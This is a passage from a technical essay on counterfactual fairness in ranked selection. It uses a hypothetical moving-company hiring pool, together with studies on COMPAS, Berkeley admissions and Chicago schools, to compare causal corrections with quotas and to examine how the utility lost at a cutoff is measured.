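The way people enter the pool can also undermine the model. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that most causal fairness models assume independent errors and a protected attribute with no causes. Together, these assumptions make the data behave like a randomized trial, so the men in the pool would, on average, look just like the women in the pool if they had been women.

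This is plausible for a whole population, because sex at birth is close to random, but much less plausible for people who chose to apply to a moving company. Suppose men in general lift 20 points more than women, but only unusually strong women apply, so the gap among applicants is 10. A non-resolving correction would then add 10 points to each woman's score, although she would have lifted 20 more as a man.

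Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a law school applicant whose disability halves the time she can study. She is probably exceptional to have applied at all, but the model would treat her as an average applicant without the disability. They proved that such a model can recover the true counterfactuals for sex only if each person's chance of being in the pool, relative to the average for his or her sex, would be the same as a man and as a woman. They consider this assumption even less reasonable for race.

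### Can race or gender be a cause?

Some critics object to the counterfactual question itself. They argue that a cause must be something one could in principle change while leaving the rest of the situation alone, as a trial changes which drug a patient gets. On this view, nobody can change an applicant's race in that way, because someone born into another racial group would have had a different family and perhaps a different school and neighbourhood. There may therefore be no fact about how much that person would have lifted.

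Kusner and colleagues answer that changing someone's race is shorthand for a combination of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all together is not. For instance, researchers have changed the names on job applications to alter the race an employer perceives. Yang and colleagues similarly follow the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow in describing race as a "bundle of sticks" that researchers can examine separately.

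These replies are more convincing for a resolving mediator than for a non-resolving one. If the company keeps the observed lifting scores, it only has to estimate how it would have scored the same applicant had it perceived her as White or as a man, which an experiment with altered applications could test. If it also corrects the lifting scores, it has to estimate how strong she would have become had she lived as a White person or as a man, which no experiment can test.

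### When the graph is uncertain

Even if race and gender can be causes, the company may have drawn the wrong arrows in its causal graph. With ten variables, there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs. Algorithms can narrow these down, and *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (Kim and Kim, 2025) uses them on two datasets that have no known causal model. But many graphs usually fit the same data equally well. Kusner and colleagues add that even with a correct graph, infinitely many equations fit the data, so any counterfactual is partly conjecture.

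A single arrow in the causal graph can greatly change the result of a fairness audit. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly resamples the data, learns a set of plausible graphs and runs the same audit on each. Its simulated data contain a protected attribute and two other variables, and the audit measures how often changing the attribute turns a negative prediction into a positive one. With one type of model and no restrictions on the graph, this rate averaged 21% but ranged from 0 to 60%. Requiring the attribute to come before the other variables raised the average to 58%. When the graph instead could not have an arrow from the attribute to one of the variables, the average fell to 0.4%, so the audit found almost no discrimination.

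A selector can choose a weaker requirement than fairness in individual counterfactuals. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, groups the variables into clusters, such as medical tests or educational background, and learns only the arrows between clusters. The method then trains a predictor to be as fair as possible in the worst case that the learned graph allows. One example is hiring for a physically demanding job, where physical test scores are a legitimate basis for the decision. The guarantee applies to groups rather than individuals, and Kusner and colleagues warned that an average effect of zero can hide strong discrimination against half the people and in favour of the other half.

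Another option is to keep the individual counterfactuals and calculate them under every causal graph that the data allow. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) does this to advise people on how to change a decision about them. A company could similarly rank its applicants under each graph and see who would get a job under some graphs but not others.

Valério, Chikahara and their colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) drops this assumption and calculates a range for each effect instead of a single number. For COMPAS scores, some ranges are too wide to be much use. The direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high score lies between a 24-point reduction and roughly zero, and the effect that being male has through a person's criminal record lies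 between −6 and +17 points.

Their range for race is narrow, with Black defendants 23 to 28 points more likely to get a high score. In the graph they learned, race has no effect on the score, either directly or through criminal record, and the whole difference comes from hidden factors associated with both race and the score, such as where people live. By contrast, in models that Valério and colleagues trained on COMPAS data to predict reoffending, changing White defendants' race to Black turned 27 to 42% of the predictions that they would not reoffend into predictions that they would.

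The two audits examined different predictions, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they also made different assumptions about hidden causes, which can affect what a correction does. Yang and colleagues' model of COMPAS has arrows from race to both prior arrests and the score, so their method changes the ranking. If Rho and colleagues' graph is right, a causal correction for race would leave every score, and therefore the racial gap, unchanged. Rho and colleagues argue that such a gap is still unfair.

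## When does a causal correction amount to a quota?

Once a company has chosen a causal model, its corrected ranking amounts to a quota if the correction moves every member of a group by the same number of points. The order within each group stays the same, so the correction only changes how many places each group gets. If the effect of race or gender varies from person to person, the two methods can select different people even when each group gets the same number of places. Under a strict reading of causal fairness, the selector may then have no better option than a lottery.

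### A constant shift

Both versions of the moving company's correction are constant shifts. If lifting is resolving, the correction replaces h(x, g, r) + v with h(x, g′, r′) + v. The difference between these scores depends only on race and gender. The error v cancels, and so does the lifting term bx, because a point of lifting counts the same for everyone. If lifting is non-resolving, the correction also changes the score by b[f(g′, r′) − f(g, r)], which depends only on race and gender.

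With Black women as the baseline group, the scores in the invented pool change by these amounts:

| Group | Lifting resolving | Lifting non-resolving |
|---|---|---|
| White men | −8 | −18 |
| Black men | −2 | −12 |
| White women | −6 | −6 |
| Black women | 0 | 0 |

The correction subtracts the same number of points from every member of a group, so it preserves their order within the group. The corrected top k therefore contains the highest scorers from each group. A quota that reserved as many places for each group as it has in the corrected top k would select the same people.

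A constant shift also amounts to a separate cutoff for each group. In the non-resolving ranking, the last of four jobs goes to WM1, whose corrected score is 51. To match him, an applicant needs 51 plus the points their group lost, which is an original score of 69 for a White man, 63 for a Black man, 57 for a White woman and 51 for a Black woman. Exactly one applicant from each group reaches that group's cutoff. An intersectional quota for four vacancies also takes the best applicant from each group, so the company hires WM1, BM1, WW1 and BW1 either way.

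With eight vacancies, the two methods agree on seven people, but the correction gives the last job to WM3 and the quota gives it to BW2. WM3 ranks above BW2 after correction because his residual is +3 and hers is +2. The correction therefore hires three White men and one Black woman, while the quota hires two of each.

With four vacancies, the resolving correction also matches a quota that reserves two places for Black men, one for a White man and one for a Black woman. These numbers result from the model and the pool, and nobody would have chosen them in advance.

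### Swapping people within a group

A quota takes the highest scorers from each group, so no other selection with the same number of places per group has a higher total Y. A correction that gives each group the same number of places as a quota therefore loses at least as much Y. The loss is equal if the correction shifts every score in a group by the same amount, and may be larger if it changes the order within a group.

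This argument doesn't establish which group totals give up the fewest points. With eight vacancies, the non-resolving correction gives up fewer points than the intersectional quota, because WM3 has 63 points and BW2 has 44. With four vacancies, the resolving correction gives up 8 points and the race quota only 1. Neither method always gives up fewer points, because they usually give the groups different numbers of places.

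### How close the correction comes to proportional

It was partly luck that the non-resolving correction matched the intersectional quota at four vacancies. If the residuals have the same distribution in all four groups, picking the four highest out of 16 is equivalent to picking four people at random. Of the 1,820 possible selections, 256 contain one person from each group, so the chance of an exact match is 14%. The chance that the top eight contains two people from each group is 10%.

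With a larger pool, the top k comes closer to proportional shares. A pool of 2,000 might include 460 White women, about the share in the simulation by Yang and colleagues. A quota would put exactly 46 of them in the top 200. If the residuals have the same distribution in every group, a causal correction will put 46 there on average, and between 35 and 57 about 95% of the time.

A large pool won't help if the residuals vary more in one group than in another. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers and have the same average score after correction, but the standard deviation is 10 points for men and 8 for women. If the scores are normally distributed, men will take about 62% of the places in the top tenth, because a constant shift aligns the averages without changing the spread, and a small top k is drawn from the extremes.

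### Does counterfactual fairness mean demographic parity?

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that the two criteria are equivalent for a population as a whole, and proves one theorem in each direction.

The first theorem is that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. A causal model explains people's data by their group and by latent variables, which are unobserved background causes such as talent. Nothing else in the model affects the latent variables, so they have the same distribution in every group. A predictor is counterfactually fair if changing someone's group wouldn't change the distribution of that person's predictions. The predictions then depend only on the latent variables, so they also have the same distribution in every group, and an equal share of each group falls above any cutoff.

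The second theorem is that anyone can turn a predictor that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one. In the proof, the predictor's output becomes a latent variable. The moving company could do this with its intersectional quota for four vacancies. It would call everyone it hired "suited" and add suitability to its causal model as a background cause. One in four members of each group is suited, so suitability is independent of group. A rule that hires the suited applicants is then counterfactually fair, because changing someone's race or gender in this model doesn't change whether they are suited.

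Rosenblatt and Witter call this modification trivial and acknowledge that it works only if one may choose the causal model. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, thinks it doesn't work at all. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), he objects that the proof treats a mathematical construct as a real cause, since "suited" in the moving company's case would just be another word for "hired".

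One of Silva's counterexamples also applies to the moving company. Suppose every applicant has two lifting scores, one as a woman and one as a man, and the company sees only one of them. Both scores are normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The company rates each applicant by how many standard deviations their observed score is above or below the average for their gender. Women's and men's ratings then have the same distribution, so parity holds at every cutoff.

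A woman who lifts 2 standard deviations more than the average woman gets a rating of 2. If ρ is 1, she would have lifted 2 standard deviations more than the average man as a man, so her rating is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, her rating as a man would have been 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Her rating then depends on her gender, even though the company's ratings satisfy parity. ρ can't be determined from any data, because nobody is observed as both a woman and a man.

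Silva traces the problem to a small detail in the equations. In X = A + ε, a person has the same error ε in every group, so someone who is unusually strong as a woman would be just as unusually strong as a man. In X = A + ε_A, a person has a separate error for each group, so this need not be true. Even an experiment could not distinguish the two equations. Yang and colleagues use a single error for each variable, which amounts to assuming that ρ is 1.

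The second theorem establishes only that someone can always construct a causal model under which a proportional quota is counterfactually fair. Silva is therefore right about the theorem if the question is whether a quota is fair under the causal process that actually produced the scores. The theorem is still a useful warning, because a company could write such a model afterward to justify a quota it had already chosen.

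The first theorem is sounder, but it assumes that group membership is not associated with the latent variables. That assumption fails in the graph that Rho and colleagues learned from COMPAS data, under which a score can be counterfactually fair and still have a large racial gap. In 2021, *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, which derives counterfactuals by matching the distributions of different groups, also showed that counterfactual fairness implies parity but that parity doesn't in general imply counterfactual fairness. Even so, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a doctoral thesis, cites Rosenblatt and Witter's theorems as proof that the two are equivalent.

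A proportional quota constrains only the group totals. In the model used by *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), counterfactual fairness requires parity among people with the same value of a latent variable. If that variable were talent, women and men would need equal chances at every level of talent.

The law school data that Kusner and colleagues used provide some evidence on how much this matters in practice. The residuals that Rosenblatt and Witter calculated from students' grades and test scores clearly differed between race-and-gender groups, and predictions built on those residuals failed a parity test. A method that modelled students' latent knowledge passed, but so did converting each student's predicted grade to a percentile within his or her group, which selects the same people as a proportional quota. The percentile method was also slightly more accurate,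 with a typical error of 0.921 against 0.936.

The causal methods also greatly changed the order of 40 randomly chosen Black men, while the percentile method kept their order by design. Rosenblatt and Witter consider preserving the order within each group a fairness goal in its own right. Silva replies that the data are so noisy that any prediction of these students' grades would order them very differently from their actual grades. He adds that a parity test may fail because the causal model is wrong rather than because the definition is flawed. Both points are reasonable, but a selector who uses residuals from a wrong model will still get the wrong group shares.

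Anthis and Veitch (2023) take a middle position in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. They argue that how bias entered the data determines which group measure matches counterfactual fairness. If race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits one, the matching measure is demographic parity. The moving company is similar, since race lowers the recorded score but doesn't affect lifting. If the bias comes from who ends up in the data, the matching measure may instead be equal prediction rates among people with the same true outcome, or predictions that are equally reliable for every group.

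Their equivalences assume that no causal effects happen to cancel exactly. A proportional quota forces them to cancel, so the parity it produces is not evidence of counterfactual fairness.

### What a resolving mediator changes

Rosenblatt and Witter's first theorem doesn't apply when a selector keeps the observed value of a resolving mediator. The mediator can have a different distribution in each group, and the corrected scores will then differ between groups too. Parity has to hold only among people with the same mediator value.

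The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the case. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women. Within departments, however, the rates did not differ significantly. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

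The basic definition of counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity here, so Berkeley fails it. If choice of department is a resolving mediator, the definition requires only equal admission rates within each department, and the data are not enough to conclude that Berkeley broke this rule. A proportional quota for women across the whole university would therefore have corrected a gap that the second version allows.

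The statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing admission rates within departments can mislead if a hidden factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Bhadane and colleagues devised a test that allows for such a factor.

In the moving company, the resolving correction leaves women with two of eight jobs because men lift more on average. Women's share would not reach one half however many people applied.

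### When the effect varies within a group

In the moving company's model, every member of a group gets the same shift. The shift varies within a group if lifting counts for half as much in a woman's score as in a man's, as in the earlier example of two applicants whose order depended on the baseline group. If both applicants are women, the weaker lifter has the higher Y, by 37 points to 35 ignoring constants, but the stronger lifter leads once the company scores everyone as a man.

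A quota can't reverse the order of these women, because it fills women's places in order of Y. If only one of them can get a job, the correction and the quota lead to different hires, and total Y is two points lower under the correction even though the number of women hired is the same.

Yang and colleagues found a stronger version of this in the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health care use. They ranked 15,675 people by how much care they had used, as a way to decide who should get extra help. Their model let the effect of age follow a different curve in each race-and-gender group, so the correction for a 70-year-old White man could differ from the one for a 40-year-old White man.

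To measure reordering within a group, Yang and colleagues divided the lowest score among those selected by the highest score among those who missed out. In the medical data, this ratio was below 0.4 in all but one case, so some people were selected with less than half the score of someone in their own group who wasn't. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.00 in every group that had a member selected. For the standard moving company data, it was between 0.88 and 0.99, which they describe as limited reordering. These results seem to conflict with their statement elsewhere that the method doesn't reorder people within a group, since a constant shift should leave the order unchanged.

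Reordering candidates within a group can be an advantage. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a university can satisfy parity by admitting only women who faced few barriers and passing over those who faced many. A quota is prone to this because it selects the highest observed scores in each group. If bias lowered one Black applicant's score by 2 points and another's by 10, a quota would ignore the difference. A causal correction could account for it, but only if the company had data on the barriers each person faced and a model of how those barriers affected scores.

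### Separate thresholds and the Pareto frontier

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) make a broader case against causal definitions of fairness. They imagine a college that has a limited number of places and knows each applicant's race and test score. The people who decide on admissions all value graduation, and they may also value diversity. Each of them assigns admitting an applicant a utility equal to the applicant's chance of graduating, plus a bonus λ if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group. People who care more about diversity have a larger λ.

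A policy is Pareto dominated if some other policy is at least as good for every decision maker and better for at least one. It is strongly dominated if some other policy is better for all of them. The Pareto frontier consists of the policies that no other policy dominates.

Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that every policy on the frontier uses a separate threshold for each group. This is because the decision makers may disagree about the value of diversity, but they agree about which applicants of the same race are more likely to graduate. All of them would therefore make the same swap as before, replacing an admitted applicant with a stronger one of the same race.

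A quota is a policy of this kind if the college admits the highest-scoring applicants in each group, since each group's threshold is then the score of the last person admitted. Some of these thresholds are not on the frontier, though. A college that admits fewer underrepresented applicants than it would if it maximized graduations gets less diversity and fewer graduates.

Causal definitions mostly lead to policies off the frontier. Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, requires the college to admit the same share of each race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. With two groups, the college has only two thresholds to choose, and the number of places and the first requirement determine both. The second requirement can then hold only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicants would break it. To meet both requirements, the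 college has to give up thresholds and reject some applicants who are stronger than others it admits from the same group.

Nilforoshan and colleagues proved similar results for counterfactual fairness and several related definitions. Any policy that satisfies one of these definitions is strongly dominated for almost every distribution of applicants, where "almost every" has a precise mathematical meaning. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the underrepresented group had fewer educational opportunities, which lowered its average preparation and test scores. For each causal definition they tried, another policy produced both more graduates and more diversity.

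### Why the college ends up with a lottery

Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result in the simulation. The only policy that satisfied it gave every applicant the same chance of admission, regardless of race or test score.

Suppose a test has only two results, high and low, and a White applicant with a high score would, as a Black applicant, have had a 70% chance of a high score and a 30% chance of a low one. If the college wants to admit every White applicant with a high score, counterfactual fairness requires that each of them would also have been admitted as a Black applicant with either score. The college must therefore admit every Black applicant, including those with low scores.

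The same reasoning also applies in the other direction. Some Black applicants would have had low scores as White applicants, and they too must be certain of admission, so the college must admit every White applicant. Because there are too few places for everyone, the college has to lower everyone's chance of admission equally. If the college added a variable that race doesn't affect, such as age, it could admit people by age, but still not by test score.

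A constant shift is an exception to this result. If every Black applicant would have scored exactly 10 points more as a White applicant, each score in one group corresponds to just one score in the other. The college can set the threshold for White applicants 10 points higher, and every applicant gets the same decision they would have gotten in the other group. The moving company's non-resolving correction works the same way. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception but expect it to be rare, because race probably affects test scores in complex ways that differ from person to person.

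Silva's correlation ρ separates the two cases. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) compare them in another college example in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*. If grades equal ability plus a fixed bonus or penalty for each group, the college can subtract the bonus or penalty and admit everyone above a threshold. If grades also contain a random error, and each person would have had a different error in the other group, only a policy that ignores grades is counterfactually fair. Subtracting the fixed amount still seems sensible in that case, which they take as an argument against counterfactual fairness as a definition.

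The moving company would never notice this problem, because CIF-Rank assumes that people keep the same residual in every group and so always produces a ranking, never a lottery. If the assumption is wrong, the ranking still corrects for the average effect of race and gender and still has a separate threshold for each group. But the company could no longer promise individual applicants that they would have ranked the same had they belonged to another group.

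The company can also avoid the lottery by treating lifting as a resolving mediator, which means accepting that gender may influence the ranking through lifting. It can then rank applicants by how much they lift, because under the theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues, a policy may depend on anything that race and gender don't affect through the disputed causal paths.

### What counts as utility

In defense of causal fairness, Silva argues that counterfactual fairness only limits what information a prediction may use. A college could predict grades in a counterfactually fair way and then set a minimum intake for some groups as a separate decision. On this view, nobody should expect the definition to produce a Pareto-optimal admissions policy.

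This reply works better for predictions than for rankings, because an applicant's rank depends on who else applied, while a student's predicted grade does not. Silva acknowledges that the original definition does not cover decisions in which people compete for limited places, which is the setting Yang and colleagues extended it to.

Another reply is that the critics measure utility by an outcome that may itself be unfair. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a bank predicting who will repay a loan. A prejudiced employer refuses to hire a qualified person, who then has no income and defaults. The default is real, but a bank that relies on it passes on the employer's prejudice. In the college example, Nilforoshan and colleagues treat graduation as good in itself, and an underrepresented student's chance of graduating may be lower for similar reasons.

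A default still harms both the bank and the borrower, even if the loan was based on a corrected score. Silva concedes that a loan or a university place can harm someone who is likely to fail, and suggests that governments or charities share the risk. That would reduce the losses from acting on a corrected prediction, but someone would still have to bear them.

Anthis and Veitch offer a more formal defence. They proved that the best counterfactually fair predictor can also be the most accurate one in a world without bias. Their proof covers bias in who enters the data, but they found no simple conditions under which the result holds when the recorded outcome is wrong. The moving company's six-point deduction for Black applicants is an error in the recorded outcome, so the proof doesn't cover it.

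Jørgensen and colleagues accept that counterfactual fairness can lead to bad policies and propose correcting the utility instead. The selector first decides which features are essential, meaning they would be a legitimate basis for the decision even if they differed between groups. The utility is fair if someone who already knew these features could not increase it by also knowing the protected attribute.

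In one simulation, 100,000 applicants competed for 50,000 places, and a mathematics test was treated as the essential feature. The utility was made fair by subtracting 0.07 for each admitted member of the majority group, which is a constant shift. Admissions from the minority group rose from 11,057 to 13,114, and the number of graduates fell from 25,670 to 25,573.

If lifting is the essential feature for the moving company, Y fails their test. A company that knew how much everyone lifts could still raise its total Y by favouring White men, because they are the only group that loses no points. Restoring the deducted points makes the utility equal to lifting. The best four applicants are then BM1, WM1, BM2 and BW1, the same four that the resolving correction selects.

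## How is the utility lost at a cutoff measured?

The simplest measure of utility leaves the observed score Y uncorrected and adds it up over the top k. Yang and colleagues use it to define the utility loss at k:

L_k = 1 − (total Y of the fairer top k) ÷ (total Y of the original top k)

Anyone whom both rankings select adds the same amount to both totals, so the loss depends only on who loses a place and who gains one:

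L_k = (total Y of the displaced − total Y of the newly admitted) ÷ (total Y of the original top k)

For example, the race quota for four vacancies replaces WM3 with BM2 and loses 1 point out of 261, or 0.4%.

The table applies the formula to every method the moving company has considered. The gender quota reserves half the places for women.

| Method | Changes with four vacancies | Loss | Changes with eight vacancies | Loss |
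|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race quota | BM2 replaces WM3 | 0.4% | None | 0 |
| Gender quota | WW1, BW1 replace BM1, WM3 | 3.8% | WW2, WW3 replace BM2, BM3 | 3.6% |
| Intersectional quota | WW1, BW1 replace WM2, WM3 | 4.2% | WW2, BW2 replace WM3, BM3 | 4.5% |
| Correction, lifting resolving | BM2, BW1 replace WM2, WM3 | 3.1% | None | 0 |
| Correction, lifting non-resolving | WW1, BW1 replace WM2, WM3 | 4.2% | WW2 replaces BM3 | 0.6% |

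Which method loses less utility depends on the cutoff. The gender quota loses less than the non-resolving correction when there are four vacancies, but six times as much when there are eight.

### What makes the loss large or small

The loss is also the product of two fractions. One is the share of places that go to a different candidate, and the other is the average score gap per swap divided by the average score in the original top k. With four vacancies, the gender quota fills half the places differently, and each swap lowers the total score by 5 points. With eight, it fills a quarter of them differently, but each swap lowers the total by 9 points because the company has already hired the strongest women. The loss is therefore nearly the same in both cases.

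No method loses utility when k equals the size of the pool, since everyone gets a job. In a small pool, the loss may not fall steadily as k grows. The non-resolving correction, for example, loses 4.2% at k = 4, 0.6% at k = 8 and 2.5% at k = 12. Testing a method at a single cutoff could therefore mislead a selector.

The loss varies more regularly with the cutoff in large pools. Suppose that half the applicants average 54 points and the other half 46, and that scores in both halves are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A proportional quota then reduces utility by 2.4% if the company hires 1% of the pool, 1.9% if it hires 10% and 1.1% if it hires 50%.

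If the gap between the groups shrinks from 8 points to 4, the loss for the top tenth falls from 1.9% to 0.5%, about a quarter of what it was. The loss falls this much because halving the gap roughly halves both the number of people the quota displaces and the utility lost in each swap.

The loss also depends on how steeply scores fall near the cutoff. BM2 is one point behind WM3, so the swap the race quota requires loses only one point. If everyone below fourth place scored 10 points lower, the same swap would lose 11 points, or 4.2%. Yang and colleagues similarly explain the larger losses they found in the medical survey, where scores run from 0 to 500 and drop sharply after the top 20. COMPAS scores, by contrast, are deciles, so the 4,162 defendants share ten values and many swaps lose no utility.

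### Where zero lies

A percentage loss makes sense only if a score of zero means something. In the medical survey it does, because the score counts visits and nights in hospital. The moving company's zero is arbitrary. If the company subtracted 40 from everyone's Y, it would hire the same people under every method, but the original total for four vacancies would fall from 261 to 101. The race quota's loss would rise from 0.4% to 1.0%, and the intersectional quota's from 4.2% to 10.9%.

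Subtracting 65 gives absurd results. The original four hires then total 1 point and the race quota's four total 0, so replacing WM3 with someone one point weaker loses 100% of the utility. Yang and colleagues state that the loss ranges from 0 to 1, which holds only if the totals can't be negative. The scores in their moving company simulation run from about −3 to 3. They shift the scores to make them non-negative when measuring reordering within groups, but their definition of utility loss doesn't include this step.

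Moving the zero doesn't affect comparisons between methods at the same cutoff in the same pool, because they all share a denominator. The intersectional quota loses 11 times as much as the race quota on either scale. Comparisons across cutoffs or datasets are less reliable. On the original scale, for example, the gender quota loses a larger fraction with four vacancies than with eight, but after the company subtracts 40, it loses 9.9% with four and 10.3% with eight.

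One remedy is to report the loss in points, which Zehlike and colleagues give as the simplest formulation. A loss of 11 points is the same wherever the scale's zero is set, but readers still need to know how much a point is worth.

### Order within the top k

Adding up scores ignores the order of the top k, which matters for a shortlist. The usual remedy is to discount each score by its position:

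DCG = Y₁/log₂(2) + Y₂/log₂(3) + … + Y_k/log₂(k + 1)

Here Y₁ is the score of the person in first place, and so on. The second person's score counts for 63% of its value and the fourth person's for 43%. Dividing by the same sum for the original ranking gives the normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which is 1 if nothing is lost. Gale and Marian (2023) use NDCG in *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking* to compare rankings before and after adding bonus points to the scores of disadvantaged groups.

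With four vacancies, the intersectional quota and the non-resolving correction select the same people, but their discounted losses differ because they rank those people differently. The quota lists them in order of Y (WM1, BM1, WW1, BW1), which gives a discounted loss of 3.1%. The correction lists them in reverse order, which gives a loss of 7.2%.

By contrast, applying the race quota to every prefix loses very little utility. The list WM1, BM1, WM2, BM2 has a discounted loss of 0.33%, compared with 0.25% when the same four people appear in order of Y.

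These figures depend on the version of NDCG. Search engine researchers often replace the score Y with 2^Y − 1, as in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022). This works for a relevance label with a few levels, but on the company's scale each extra point would double a candidate's value. The non-resolving correction's discounted loss would then be 58%, almost entirely because WM1 moves from first place to fourth.

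For learning to rank, Yang and colleagues also use average precision. At each place i, precision P_i is the share of the first i people on the predicted list who are also among the first i on the reference list. Average precision is the sum of P_i over the places held by someone from the reference top k, divided by k.

The race quota's list is WM1, WM2, BM1, BM2, and average precision compares it with the original ranking. Precision is 1 at each of the first three places. BM2 isn't in the original top four, so the fourth place adds nothing, and average precision is 3/4. It would still be 3/4 if the company had given the last job to BW4, the weakest applicant in the pool, although the loss in Y would be 9.6% instead of 0.4%. Average precision uses only places, so it has no zero-point problem, but it can't distinguish an applicant just outside the original top four from one far below it.

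The choice of reference list matters even more. Yang and colleagues found an average precision of 91% with non-resolving corrections to both training and new records, compared with 77% for the ordinary ranker. This difference does not show that the correction increased utility. White men were so overrepresented in the original top places that a roughly proportional list could share only about three quarters of its names with the original. The 91% therefore almost certainly measures agreement with the corrected ranking, so the two rankers were scored against different reference lists.

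### Putting the loss on a better scale

NDCG still depends on where zero is set on the relevance scale. Gienapp, Fröbe and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Impact of Negative Relevance Judgments on NDCG* that negative labels make the measure unbounded, and that common software avoids this by setting them to zero. They propose rescaling NDCG so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1.

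The same idea works for simple totals. The four weakest applicants have 165 points between them, so the best and worst possible selections differ by 261 − 165 = 96 points. The intersectional quota loses 11 of those points, or 11.5%, and adding the same number to every score would not change that percentage. But the percentage now depends on the scores of applicants nobody would hire. If one more person from each group applied, each with a score of 10, the quota would select the same four people and its loss would fall to 5.0%.

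Another option is to divide the average loss per hire by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 9.3 points in this pool. The intersectional quota loses 2.75 points per hire, or 0.29 standard deviations, with either four or eight vacancies. The percentage loss in the table rises from 4.2% to 4.5% only because its denominator, the average score in the original top k, falls as k grows. Dividing by the standard deviation also allows comparisons between scores on different scales, although a group of very weak applicants would still make the loss look smaller by widening the spread.

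Neither scale shows what the points are worth to the selector, which takes data on outcomes, such as the graduations that Nilforoshan and colleagues count in their simulated college. Ellison and Pathak (2021) show how much difference this can make in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, a study of Chicago's two most selective public high schools. In 2010 these schools replaced racial quotas with preferences based on an applicant's neighbourhood. Applicants get a composite score out of 100, based on an entrance exam, a state test and school grades. At one of the schools, Walter Payton, the average would be 99.1 if the school admitted purely by score, and it was 98.0 under the neighbourhood plan, a loss of 1.1%.

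Ellison and Pathak then compared students' composite scores with their later results in Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test college-level courses. They gave one point for a grade of 3, two for a 4 and three for a 5, and added up each student's points. Students with a composite score of 99 averaged about 11 points, and those with 98 averaged about 8. So a score about 1% lower went with over a quarter fewer AP points. Part of this gap arises because students with lower scores tend to attend schools that offer fewer AP courses. Even so, when scores bunch near the maximum, expressing a loss as a percentage of the score can make a large loss look trivial.

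### Comparing methods at equal representation

On any measure of loss, a method can score well by changing very little. With four vacancies, the race quota has by far the smallest loss in the table, but the company hires no women under it. To get one person from each group, the company would still have to change two of its four hires, the same number as with no quota. It would have to change one under the gender quota or the resolving correction, and none under the intersectional quota or the non-resolving correction. The methods with losses of 0.4% and 4.2% therefore achieve different things.

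A fairer test holds representation constant and asks how much each method loses to reach it. For the number of women among four hires, the smallest possible losses are:

| Women hired | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss | 0 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

This is a trade-off curve, and it gets steeper because each additional woman adds less utility than the last and replaces a man who would have added more. The gender quota is on the curve, hiring two women and losing 3.8% of the utility. The resolving correction hires one woman and loses 3.1%, about twice the minimum loss for hiring one, so it is off the curve.

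The correction also hires one more Black man than the uncorrected ranking did, so it is not necessarily wasteful. The excess loss disappears if the comparison holds fixed the number hired from each of the four groups, and the same is true for every constant shift. All the differences in the company's table therefore come from how many places each group gets. They don't show that either quotas or corrections inherently lose more utility.

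Ellison and Pathak made this kind of comparison for two goals at once, by giving bonus points for race, for low income or for both and varying the amounts. They then compared what the plans achieved at Payton for the same average score of 98.0:

| Plan | Black or Hispanic students | Low-income students |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood plan in use | 37% | 25% |
| Bonus for race only | 53% | 28% |
| Bonus for low income only | 37% | 43% |
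| Bonuses for both | 48% | 40% |

The four plans would tie if compared only on average score. When they held racial diversity constant instead, Ellison and Pathak found that the two schools could have avoided about three quarters of the drop in average scores. They also note that the bonus for both race and low income looks attractive to anyone who values both kinds of diversity, because the curves bend sharply. Compared with the bonus for low income only, it raises the share of Black and Hispanic students by 11 percentage points and lowers the share of low-income students by 3 points.

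Drawing such a curve requires choosing which groups to count and fixing the cutoff. New York's high schools can't fix it in advance, because a citywide matching system determines how far down its list each school will go. Gale and Marian therefore set bonus points to reduce disparity across all cutoffs, with more weight on the small ones. They measure disparity as the difference between a group's share of those selected and its share of the pool. If 30% of applicants but 20% of those admitted have low incomes, removing the disparity would require shifting a tenth of the places to low-income applicants.

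## How much utility has each approach lost in experiments?

Yang and colleagues seem to have made the only direct comparison of a quota and a causal correction on the same ranking, using their simulated moving company. The race quota lost almost no utility, and the correction lost slightly more. This result is less reliable than it looks, because the 2020 and 2021 versions of the paper give different losses for the same experiment, and some of the group shares don't fit the model that generated the data.

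### The simulated moving company

In the model, women lift 1 unit less than men on average, and each unit of lifting adds 0.8 to the qualification score Y. Y is also directly reduced by another 0.12 for women and by 0.08 for Black applicants. Race has no effect on lifting. For the correction, Yang and colleagues treated lifting as a resolving mediator. The quota was proportional and applied only to race.

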